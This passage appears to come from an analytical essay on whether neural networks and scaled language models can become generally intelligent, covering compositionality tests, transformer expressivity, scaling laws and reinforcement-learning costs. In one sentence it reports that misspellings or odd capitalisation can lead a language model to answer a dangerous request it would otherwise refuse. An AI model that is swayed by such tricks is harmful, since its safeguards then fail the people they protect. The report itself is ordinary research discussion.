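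Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network with the best reported performance. They generated 100 new phrases in the same kind of language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It did well on one of Lake and Baroni's own test phrases but, after a change of a single word, gave the intended answer for only 46% of the assignments, or 70% if a second reading of the phrase also counts. Its accuracy on that phrase was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although the choice of colour should make no difference.

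The network could also learn only rules similar to those in its training, all of which produced between two and eight discs. It could learn "repeat three times" but not "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once", which only requires leaving the input unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn those rules, even though its training included rules that produced three and five.

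This is strong evidence against the claim about that network, but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because the network was small and had learned only this task. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on their new phrases. They strongly suspect people would do better, and they are surely right about the gap at four.

Large language models look better. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, point out that these models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. But Griffiths and colleagues also report that misspellings or odd capitalisation can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would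 otherwise refuse, which a systematic reasoner would not do. People have similar lapses, such as judging an argument valid because they like its conclusion.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with the representations. The definitions of AGI compared earlier require only the behaviour. But the representations still matter in practice, because nobody can test a system on every case, and a system that uses one rule throughout is safer to trust on untested cases.

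### A network that cannot copy a zero

The failure to learn "repeat once" is an old problem. Copying, which mathematicians call the identity function, is about the simplest rule there is. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a version of a well-known example in which a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only odd ones, which all end in 1.

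Take numbers of four digits, and a network with four inputs and four outputs in which every output unit receives every input. The unit for the last digit computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

where f squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the digit is 1. If t is the correct digit and the loss is −ln p, as it was for language models, the slopes are

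∂L/∂wᵢ = (y − t)xᵢ and ∂L/∂b = y − t

In training, t is always 1 and y is always a little less than 1, so y − t is negative. Each update therefore raises the bias b and never lowers any weight. The last input x₄ is also always 1, so w₄ rises by the same amount as b. No training example shows that the output should depend on x₄ rather than simply being high.

Suppose that the weights and bias started at zero and that training has raised b and w₄ to 3 and the other weights to 1. For the training number 0001, the sum is 6 and y is 0.998, close to the correct value of 1. For the even number 0110, the sum is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and y is 0.993, so the network outputs 0111. More training on odd numbers only raises the bias further.

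The other three output units have been trained on plenty of zeros and have learned to copy them. This doesn't help the last unit, because each output unit has its own weights, and training updates them without using what the other units have learned. Extra layers would let the output units share some intermediate results, but the last unit could still be right on every training example by always outputting 1.

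The examples do not determine the rule. "Copy all four digits" and "copy three digits, then write 1" fit every odd number equally well. People prefer the first rule because it seems simpler. This network has no simple way to express that rule, because it represents "each output equals its input" as four unrelated facts, one for each digit.

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Gary Marcus argued from failures like this one that the networks of the time learned associations between particular inputs and outputs instead of operations over variables. A variable is a placeholder that can take any value, and giving it a value is called variable binding. To copy any input, a system needs something like the rule "output x, whatever x is", where x is a variable. In 2012, Marcus predicted that deep learning would have trouble with abstract ideas such as "identical to".

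His diagnosis fits the example, but the problem can be fixed without a symbolic program. If all four output units have to share one weight and one bias, each digit's output is f(wx + b). Training on the first three digits, which include both zeros and ones, then produces a network that copies the fourth digit correctly too. Convolutional networks similarly share weights across an image. The example therefore shows a limit of networks that learn separate weights for each output, not of neural networks in general.

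### What attention changes

Transformers share weights too, and attention gives them something close to variable binding. At every token, the network uses the same learned matrices to compute three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes values mostly from the tokens that match best. It can therefore learn an instruction such as "find what followed the last equals sign and repeat it", where the place it looks is the variable and whatever it finds there is the variable's value. Griffiths and colleagues liken this to an ordinary computer looking up an address in memory.

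Attention makes general rules easy to express but doesn't guarantee that training finds them. Lake and Baroni's network was a transformer and still could not learn to repeat a word once. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a task that a network could solve only by learning general rules. The problems come from finite groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to certain laws. For example, the hours on a clock form a group in which adding 5 hours to 9 o'clock gives 2 o'clock. Each training sequence listed up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", and the network had to predict the next result. Every sequence reassigned the 16 symbols at random, so k might stand for 2 o'clock in one sequence and 7 o'clock in the next. The network therefore could not store the meaning of k in its parameters and had to work it out from the other facts each time.

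A transformer with only four layers learned to do this almost perfectly, given enough facts, even when neither the fact being tested nor its mirror image (bk for kb) appeared earlier in the sequence. It did equally well on eight-element groups that Todd and colleagues had left out of training. It failed on magmas, structures that need not obey any laws, where no method could do better than guessing.

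Todd and colleagues then tested the network's attention components one at a time, taking a component's activity from a sequence that contained the answer and inserting it into a sequence that did not. One component raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, and no other raised it by more than 0.08. That component looked up the matching fact and copied its answer, whatever the symbol. The network had also learned to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged (if dc = c, then dp = p). It could also rule out answers, because in a group xb and xy cannot be equal unless b and y are the same element.

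So networks can learn to handle variables, and researchers can sometimes find the part that does it. But this network's methods were less reliable than algebra. It was about 60% accurate on problems that required chaining several facts by the associative law. Its copying component, though a useful shortcut, also copied answers from mirror-image facts in groups where order matters, so the answers could be wrong.

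### Programs and circuits

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* also raises a more general worry, that networks are like circuits while intelligence needs something more like programs. Signals pass only once through a circuit's fixed set of gates, whereas a program can loop and so spend longer on harder problems. One pass through a transformer is like a circuit, since a model with 100 layers does 100 layers of work whether the question is easy or hard.

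William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, provided that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly (logarithmically) with the length of the input. Such a circuit has a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and its number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Its gates can check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰.

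TC⁰ includes addition, multiplication and sorting, but probably not some tasks that look easier. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps, such as "swap the second and the fifth". This task is outside TC⁰ if two particular classes of problem are different, as most theorists believe. In that case, every transformer, however it is trained, has some list length beyond which it cannot always give the right answer in a single pass.

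The task is trivial with pencil and paper because you can write down the order after each swap. A language model can do the same when it writes intermediate steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cups problem and every other problem that requires keeping track of a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of problems a computer can handle efficiently. The last two results assume a small change to the standard transformer design.

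This answers the circuit objection for models that write out their reasoning, as all the leading ones now do. It also answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's case. They argued that networks cannot be productive because adding memory means adding units, which changes the network, whereas a Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program. The text a language model writes serves as its tape, though this tape is finite, as is the memory of every real computer.

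These theorems are about what a network could compute with the right weights, and training can fall far short of finding them. Multiplication can be done in a single pass, but in 2022 Marcus pointed out that Minerva, Google's best mathematical model at the time, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

### Is learning intelligence from data intractable?

A theorem about learning itself would be much more damaging. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claimed to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as needed and use any learning method at all. In each situation s, some set of behaviours Bₛ counts as human-like, out of the set B of everything the system could do. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

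Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

The fraction on the right is the success rate of picking behaviours at random, and ε is a small margin. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to succeed slightly more often.

They proved that even this is intractable. The proof starts with the problem of distinguishing data that some short program gets entirely right from data on which no short program beats chance. A fast learning method would solve this problem, since one could run the method and check whether the result beat chance. But the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which includes many famous scheduling and logic problems. So a fast method for learning human-like behaviour would give fast (randomised) methods for all the problems in NP, which hardly anyone thinks possible.

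The proof requires the learning method to work for every distribution of situations and behaviours that an engineer might face. Michael Guerzhoy objected to this in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The distributions that make the problem hard encode hard puzzles, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that human behaviour follows such a distribution. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to identify the relevant distributions, and account for the fact that any actual learning system favours some solutions over others, perhaps the right ones.

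Van Rooij and colleagues' intractability theorem is about the worst case, which may have nothing to do with people. The same reasoning would apply to labelling photographs correctly, which networks learned to do years ago. Language models also predict human text far better than chance, so at least that part of human behaviour isn't among the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that text is only a small part of what people do, but they would then have to argue for intractability from facts about the rest of human behaviour, not from the theorem. Even if the theorem did apply, it would count against every method of learning from data, including symbolic methods.

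### Sublime's case against networks

In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argues on engineering rather than theoretical grounds that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. The article appeared in a leading AI journal, and the AAAI conference reprinted its abstract in 2025. Sublime's main premises reasonably described many networks at the time, but most of them describe today's systems poorly.

The premise that a network's inputs and outputs are fixed, so that changing them means training again from scratch, is only partly true. A language model's output format is fixed, but that format is text, which includes computer code and commands, so a model that can write commands can operate anything that accepts them. New input doesn't always require retraining from scratch either. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who are critical of exaggerated claims about networks, describe how researchers trained a network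 on artificial languages, then gave it a new vocabulary and continued training it on English.

Sublime also argues that training needs an objective with a computable slope, which many complex tasks lack. But reinforcement learning needs a slope only for the probabilities of the model's own choices, not for the score. For example, AlphaGo Zero, which Sublime cites, learned Go by playing against itself, even though winning a game of Go has no slope.

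The claim that networks cannot learn symbolically has held up the least well over time. Sublime is right that gradient-based training gives programmers no way to insert hard rules, but the network in the algebra experiments still learned to use some rules.

Sublime's argument about diminishing returns is more interesting. He says that for a fixed network and a fixed problem, each further round of training brings less improvement, until progress stops. This is plausible, though he assumes it rather than proving it, and we can't infer from it where progress stops. AlphaGo Zero presumably had a ceiling too, and that ceiling was well above the level of the best human players.

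Sublime's last premise was that AI lacked generality. His evidence was that his article had to discuss game players, image generators and chatbots as three separate categories. A single model, Astra, now writes software and learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically take. AI still has trouble with one of Sublime's requirements for AGI, that the system remember the problems it has met and not repeat its mistakes. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but a system that kept learning while in use could still be a neural network.

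### Hybrids, and how to settle the matter

Most critics do not want to abandon neural networks. In 2022 the magazine Noema published an exchange between Marcus and two defenders of deep learning, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun agreed that human-like AI has to be able to manipulate symbols, but argued that it could learn to do so. They saw symbols as mainly a cultural invention that people learn through general learning abilities, and thought a network could learn them from examples in the same way. They admitted that the models of 2022 were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. But critics had declared neural networks finished several times since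 the 1960s, and the networks had got past each supposed limit.

Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that past success is weak evidence that the next problem will be solved, especially when the same problem keeps coming back. The failures all involved new combinations and situations unlike the training data, where he and others had predicted trouble decades earlier. He favoured building in some symbolic machinery from the start. Infants in his laboratory had generalised abstract patterns beyond the examples they heard, which suggests that people do not need years of schooling to acquire rules. A little built-in structure can also make learning much more efficient, as it did in LeCun's own convolutional networks.

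The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Marcus has never said that symbol manipulation is impossible to learn, and he complained that Browning and LeCun had attributed this view to him. He also counts a network that has learned to manipulate symbols as a hybrid. By that standard the little algebra network is a hybrid, and perhaps any network that could be an AGI is too. If so, the hybrid position doesn't conflict with the possibility claim. They conflict only if "hybrid" means a network joined to a separate symbolic component, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, that does something the network could not learn to do.

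Researchers could test that version by training a network with no symbolic component on a task governed by a rule, such as multiplying long numbers, and keeping all numbers above a certain length out of the training data. The network could write out intermediate steps but could not call a calculator. They would then test it on increasingly long numbers, and repeat this with larger networks and more varied training. If Browning and LeCun are right, accuracy outside the training range should approach accuracy inside it. If Marcus is right, errors should keep appearing just outside that range, however large the network, and should disappear when a symbolic component does the multiplication.

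In the two small experiments described earlier, the algebra network handled groups it had never seen, but Lake and Baroni's network failed at nine repetitions after training on two to eight. The leading commercial models are far more capable than either, but they are poorly suited to such tests because outsiders rarely know what was in their training data and the models can often use a code interpreter.

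## The argument from scaling, premise by premise

Even if some neural network could be generally intelligent, a language model might be the wrong kind of network. The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse set out the usual argument that scaling one up will produce AGI in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, mainly in order to attack it:

1. Predicting the next word is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that solved it could also solve every other problem in AI.
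2. Language models get steadily better at predicting the next word as developers add parameters, data and training time, and the level where this trend flattens out is at least as good as human performance.
3. So if developers keep scaling language models, the models will eventually predict text as well as people do, and will then be AGI.

People usually support the first premise by arguing that answering questions as well as a person does is AI-complete, and that any question becomes a prediction problem if you ask what text comes after it. To predict the word after "The cause of this patient's fever is", a perfect predictor has to make a diagnosis. A commenter on Skalse's essay doubted that language can convey that much, since it is very hard to describe a face well enough for someone else to draw it. Skalse replied that you could describe the face as a grid of coloured squares, but did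 not hold the view very strongly.

### Why predicting text might take intelligence

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the fullest case for scaling. It measures a model's error in bits per character, which is 8 for a model that knows nothing. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 its text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. Branwen put human performance near 0.7.

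Each stage is harder than the one before and reduces the error by less. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", but a model that always got such pronouns right would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Treating a dead character as alive, or predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, adds even less to the average error. Yet these mistakes distinguish the model from a person. Branwen concludes that the last reductions in error require reasoning, because by then the model has learned all the easy patterns.

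Branwen also suggests how this could happen. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first it memorises. But internet text contains far too many sums to memorise, and with enough data and training the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them. On this view, small models trained on little data fail to reason because they can predict that data well enough without reasoning.

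Branwen also had good reasons for doubt. Many methods, such as AIXI, would produce intelligence given unlimited resources. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing obscure facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded Branwen largely because its loss was still falling along the predicted curve at a size where Branwen had expected the curve to bend.

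### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported that curve in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss follows a power law in parameters, in data and in computation, as long as the other two are not limiting the model. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered.

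Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly which word a writer will choose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

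Their own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, it becomes

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the second model would need 100 times as much computation to train. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of 1.94. A loss of 1.81 corresponds to a probability of 16%, and the floor, E, corresponds to 18%.

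Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. disagreed about how to spend extra computation. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan's results suggested making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's suggested increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann's team tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, so developers had been building models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

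Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier study's small models and partly to its learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of the training steps shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the disagreement to the small models, and to leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points to the uncounted computation in the last layer, the warm-up period at the start of training, and poor tuning. These explanations overlap, and they all imply that a clean-looking curve, fitted mostly to small models, led to bad recommendations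 for large ones.

Hoffmann's formula also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. They were suspicious because the original study's error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken over 600,000 training runs. One of that study's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The new constants lower the loss in the worked example from about 1.97 to 1.89.

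The practical advice still holds under the new fit, which gives about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used that ratio, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds when the inputs change quite a lot. The loss floor is less certain, since Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 1.82 ± 0.03 instead of 1.69. If they are right, a model of this kind may be unable to reach, at any size, the loss of 1.81 that the original constants predict for the larger model. This matters a good deal for the argument about AGI, which depends on how low the loss can go.

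### What developers do now

Developers no longer follow either rule closely. Both rules minimise the cost of training, but a company with many users also spends a lot on running its model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. As the research group Epoch AI explains in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, it makes sense for such a company to train a smaller model on more text than the rules recommend. Meta released both Llama 2 and Llama 3 in a 70-billion-parameter version, but according to Epoch AI's data, Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2, and used roughly ten times the computation.

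Developers now normally train models on more data per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. By August 2025, recent models whose parameters anyone can download used about 20 times the recommended amount, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That figure counts only active parameters, because many newer models use just some of their parameters for each token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers have also extended the early formulas to cover running costs, data quality and training settings.

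*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says we should treat a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. That seems the right way to read the second premise. Loss has fallen smoothly over the range people have measured, which is good evidence about somewhat larger models trained the same way, but much weaker evidence about models a million times larger.

### People are bad at predicting text

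In Skalse's version of the argument, AGI should arrive once a model predicts text as well as people do. But models passed that point years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess passages of web text one token at a time. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters, about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much, since seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%.

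The comparison is a little unfair to people, who don't normally think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues looked only at whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. But nobody thinks the 125-million-parameter model was an AGI, so predicting text better than a person can't be enough for general intelligence.

The reason is that the loss is an average. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens, and getting one of them right takes real reasoning. One model gives that token a probability of 50% and another gives it 99%. Their losses on the token are 0.69 and 0.01, but averaged over the passage, the difference is only 0.0007. The first model can make up that difference by being slightly better at guessing names and commas. Models know far more names than people do, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that this may distort comparisons with people. It adds that a model could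 beat people at prediction and still be bad at planning.

This follows from Branwen's claim that the last bits are the deepest. If reasoning makes so little difference to the average loss, a model can get a very good average without it. But that leaves only the claim that a language model will be an AGI at some lower loss, and nobody knows what that loss is or whether a real model can reach it.

### Answering any question, or containing the parts

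Skalse offers two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that a language model at the limit of its performance would predict so well that you could get a human-level answer to anything just by prompting it. The other is to say that such a model would contain circuits for all or most of the tasks that make up intelligent behaviour, though someone might have to extract those circuits and use them.

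A model could satisfy the second without satisfying the first. If you give a pure text predictor the statement of a famous unsolved problem followed by the word "Proof", the most likely continuation is a failed proof, because most proofs of such problems on the internet fail. The model might be able to do better, but its training doesn't reward that.

Reinforcement learning changes this by rewarding correct answers instead of likely ones. A commenter on Skalse's essay pointed out that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came from carefully chosen training data rather than a much larger model. Skalse counted this as a minor addition to a big transformer. Today's developers rely on the second repair, pretraining a model in the hope that it will pick up useful abilities and then training it further to use them. Skalse considered this repair much murkier than the first.

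Skalse doubted that pretraining produces those abilities, since predicting the wording of research papers is a very different task from doing research. People have often wrongly assumed that a program that can do one thing must be able to do another. Chess programs beat the best human players by searching through moves, though many people had thought they would need abstract ideas such as "controlling the centre". An enormous collection of shallow rules of thumb might similarly be enough to predict text.

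One commenter replied that internet text is full of people reasoning and testing ideas, so the simplest program that predicts it well may have to reason too. The commenter also thought that Skalse's objection would apply equally to humans, who do science even though their brains learn a very different task, which is to repeat whatever brought rewards such as food and sex. Skalse answered that other animals learn from the same rewards and don't become scientists. Both points seem right. Training on one task can produce very different abilities, as it did in humans, but it doesn't always do so.

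The small algebra network described earlier also provides some direct evidence. It was trained only on prediction, and it learned some real rules along with an unreliable shortcut. A large language model probably contains a similar mixture.

### The lookup table and the ladder

Skalse's best objection is to the word "eventually". Imagine a program that stores its entire training text in a table. If a passage is in the table, the program predicts whatever usually came next; otherwise, it gives every token the same probability. With enough text and storage, this program also reaches the lowest possible loss. It satisfies the premises as well as a language model does, so the argument would also show that we can build an AGI by making a big enough table.

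In a sense we could, but the table would be far too big to build, as the earlier example of a model with 100-token inputs showed. So the argument needs another premise, that language models will reach the required loss with a practical amount of data and computation. Neither of the original premises supports this one.

A lookup table learns nothing about passages it hasn't seen, and almost every long passage is new. Language models do improve on new text, so the objection doesn't show that they are like lookup tables. People have measured the rate of improvement, so we can at least estimate how much computation and text a given loss would require. On Hoffmann's original constants, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above the floor, and each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the gap. Getting within 0.03 of the floor would take a million times Chinchilla's computation and 1.4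 quadrillion tokens of text. If AGI needs a loss that low, pretraining alone will not produce it in practice. The requirements could be quite manageable if AGI needs only a slightly lower loss than models have now. We can't determine from the scaling laws how low the loss must be.

Skalse also compares scaling to building a ladder to the moon. Ladders do get you off the ground, and the height you reach is proportional to the material you use, but it doesn't follow that you could reach the moon by building a big enough ladder. An example closer to the history of AI is the argument that intelligence consists of knowing enough facts, that logical statements can express facts, and that we therefore just need to write down enough of them. Cyc's staff have spent decades doing this without reaching general intelligence.

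Real techniques have often failed like this. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple tests, can get 45% on a standard image-recognition test, but Skalse says they cannot reach 99%. Search was enough for chess, but Go needed more than search. In both cases the early progress was real, but it was poor evidence that the same method would reach the harder goal.

We know why a ladder to the moon would fail, but nobody has found a comparable reason why loss should stop falling soon. Some of Kaplan's trends held while the scale grew by a factor of more than ten million, which makes a sudden stop just beyond the measured range less likely. The ladder is more promising in another respect, because getting to the moon does require height, whereas low loss is useful only if it brings intelligence with it.

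### From lower loss to cognitive ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, focus on this link. They divide the scaling hypothesis into two versions. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law when developers use more computation. A flattening curve would falsify this. But they think the weak version is uninteresting by itself, since hardly anyone would care about loss if it were unrelated to what models can do.

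The strong version is that as loss falls, new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could falsify this claim, because it leaves open which abilities will appear and when. If a larger model shows no new abilities, an advocate can still say that the next one will.

An idea called the compression hypothesis connects the two versions. A model can't memorise text it has never seen, so to predict new text well it has to find compact regularities in its training data. The hypothesis is that these regularities amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

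There is some evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers have found that a language model can build an internal representation of an Othello board, and that this representation affects the model's moves. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin count this as progress. But they point out that almost nobody has measured how simple trained models are, or how that simplicity changes during training, and the hypothesis depends on both.

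They also think we lack good tests of cognitive ability in machines. Reports in 2024 gave GPT-4 an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. IQ scores are informative about people partly because people who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the models' scores effectively meaningless, because there is no evidence that the tests measure the same thing in a machine. They don't conclude that the models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

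They are right that the strong version can't be falsified as they state it, but this is partly because they define emergent abilities as unpredictable. (Whether new abilities really do appear suddenly is a separate question.) An advocate of scaling can drop that requirement and make a definite prediction. In 2020, for example, Branwen guessed from the graphs that models would master WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters.

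The claim that scaling will lead to AGI has the same weakness and the same remedy. No failure can refute the claim that a large enough model will be an AGI. But if the claim is that a model trained with at most 10²⁸ operations will be an AGI, a failure with that much compute would refute it. Adding the premise about compute that Skalse found missing would therefore also make the claim testable.

### How much text there is

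Any such budget has to include text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 292 trillion. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier findings that about four passes through a dataset work almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Further passes bring meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains stop at around 40. So four passes through Kimi K2's dataset could be nearly as useful as roughly 60 trillion tokens of new text. That is more than enough for Hoffmann's 1-trillion-parameter model, but only about a fifth of what the larger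 one needs. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is text written by AI models.

Hoffmann's formula is not much use for planning in this situation because it treats every training token as new. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that it therefore can't represent overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Bryant proposes a formula that separates the amount of distinct data from the amount of training. When fitted to smaller runs, this formula predicted the results of larger ones at least as well as any earlier formula on all five published sets of language-model results that Bryant tried. According to the formula, as data becomes more expensive, it is better to collect less of it and train on it more times.

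Training time may be another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the training runs of leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that it rarely makes economic sense to train for more than about nine months. On that trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so growth could then slow unless developers compensate with more chips.

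### The price of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of human text, because a model can practise on any problem whose answer a program can check. But it takes large increases in computation to keep improving a model this way. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare more reinforcement learning with more computation when the model answers. He found that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning typically brought the same gain as 100 times as much computation for answering.

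In *How well does RL scale*, a forum post on the same work, Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining:

- Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining computation.
- Two earlier estimates suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in computation for answering.
- Reinforcement learning needs about twice as many factors of ten as answering does, so a thousandfold increase there becomes a millionfold increase here.

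An improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would therefore take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord called this an educated guess. At least the second step has some independent support. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that using a tenth of the training computation requires about 25 times as much computation to produce answers, and that the best performance still requires a lot of both kinds.

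Reinforcement learning takes so much compute partly because the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, the text supplies a correct answer at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of this training than from an hour of pretraining.

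Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has brought impressive gains, but attributes them to how little computation developers used for it at first. They could afford to multiply that small amount many times over, but soon they won't be able to. Most further gains from this kind of training would then have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so an answer that is expensive today may soon be cheap. It also points out that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin. The explanation from information also has a gap. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, it would need more computation at every level, but multiplying that computation by 100 would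 still bring the same improvement. The returns get worse only if the inefficiency grows during training. That might happen if the model moves on to harder problems that take longer to attempt, because each score then takes more computation to obtain.

Progress has not stalled so far. The best score on the paid freelance projects described earlier rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. This doesn't refute Ord, whose figures are for the gains from more reinforcement learning when the method stays the same. Developers have had time to improve their methods and to let models work for longer. But if better methods produced much of the rise, it is weaker evidence for the scaling claim, which allows only modest changes to existing models.

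## Sceptics' predictions and what language models have done

Scaling laws don't show how low the loss has to be for general intelligence, so both sides now argue largely from what the models have done. Some achievements, especially in mathematics, came years earlier than almost anyone expected, but the same models still make mistakes a child would not.

### Two theorems

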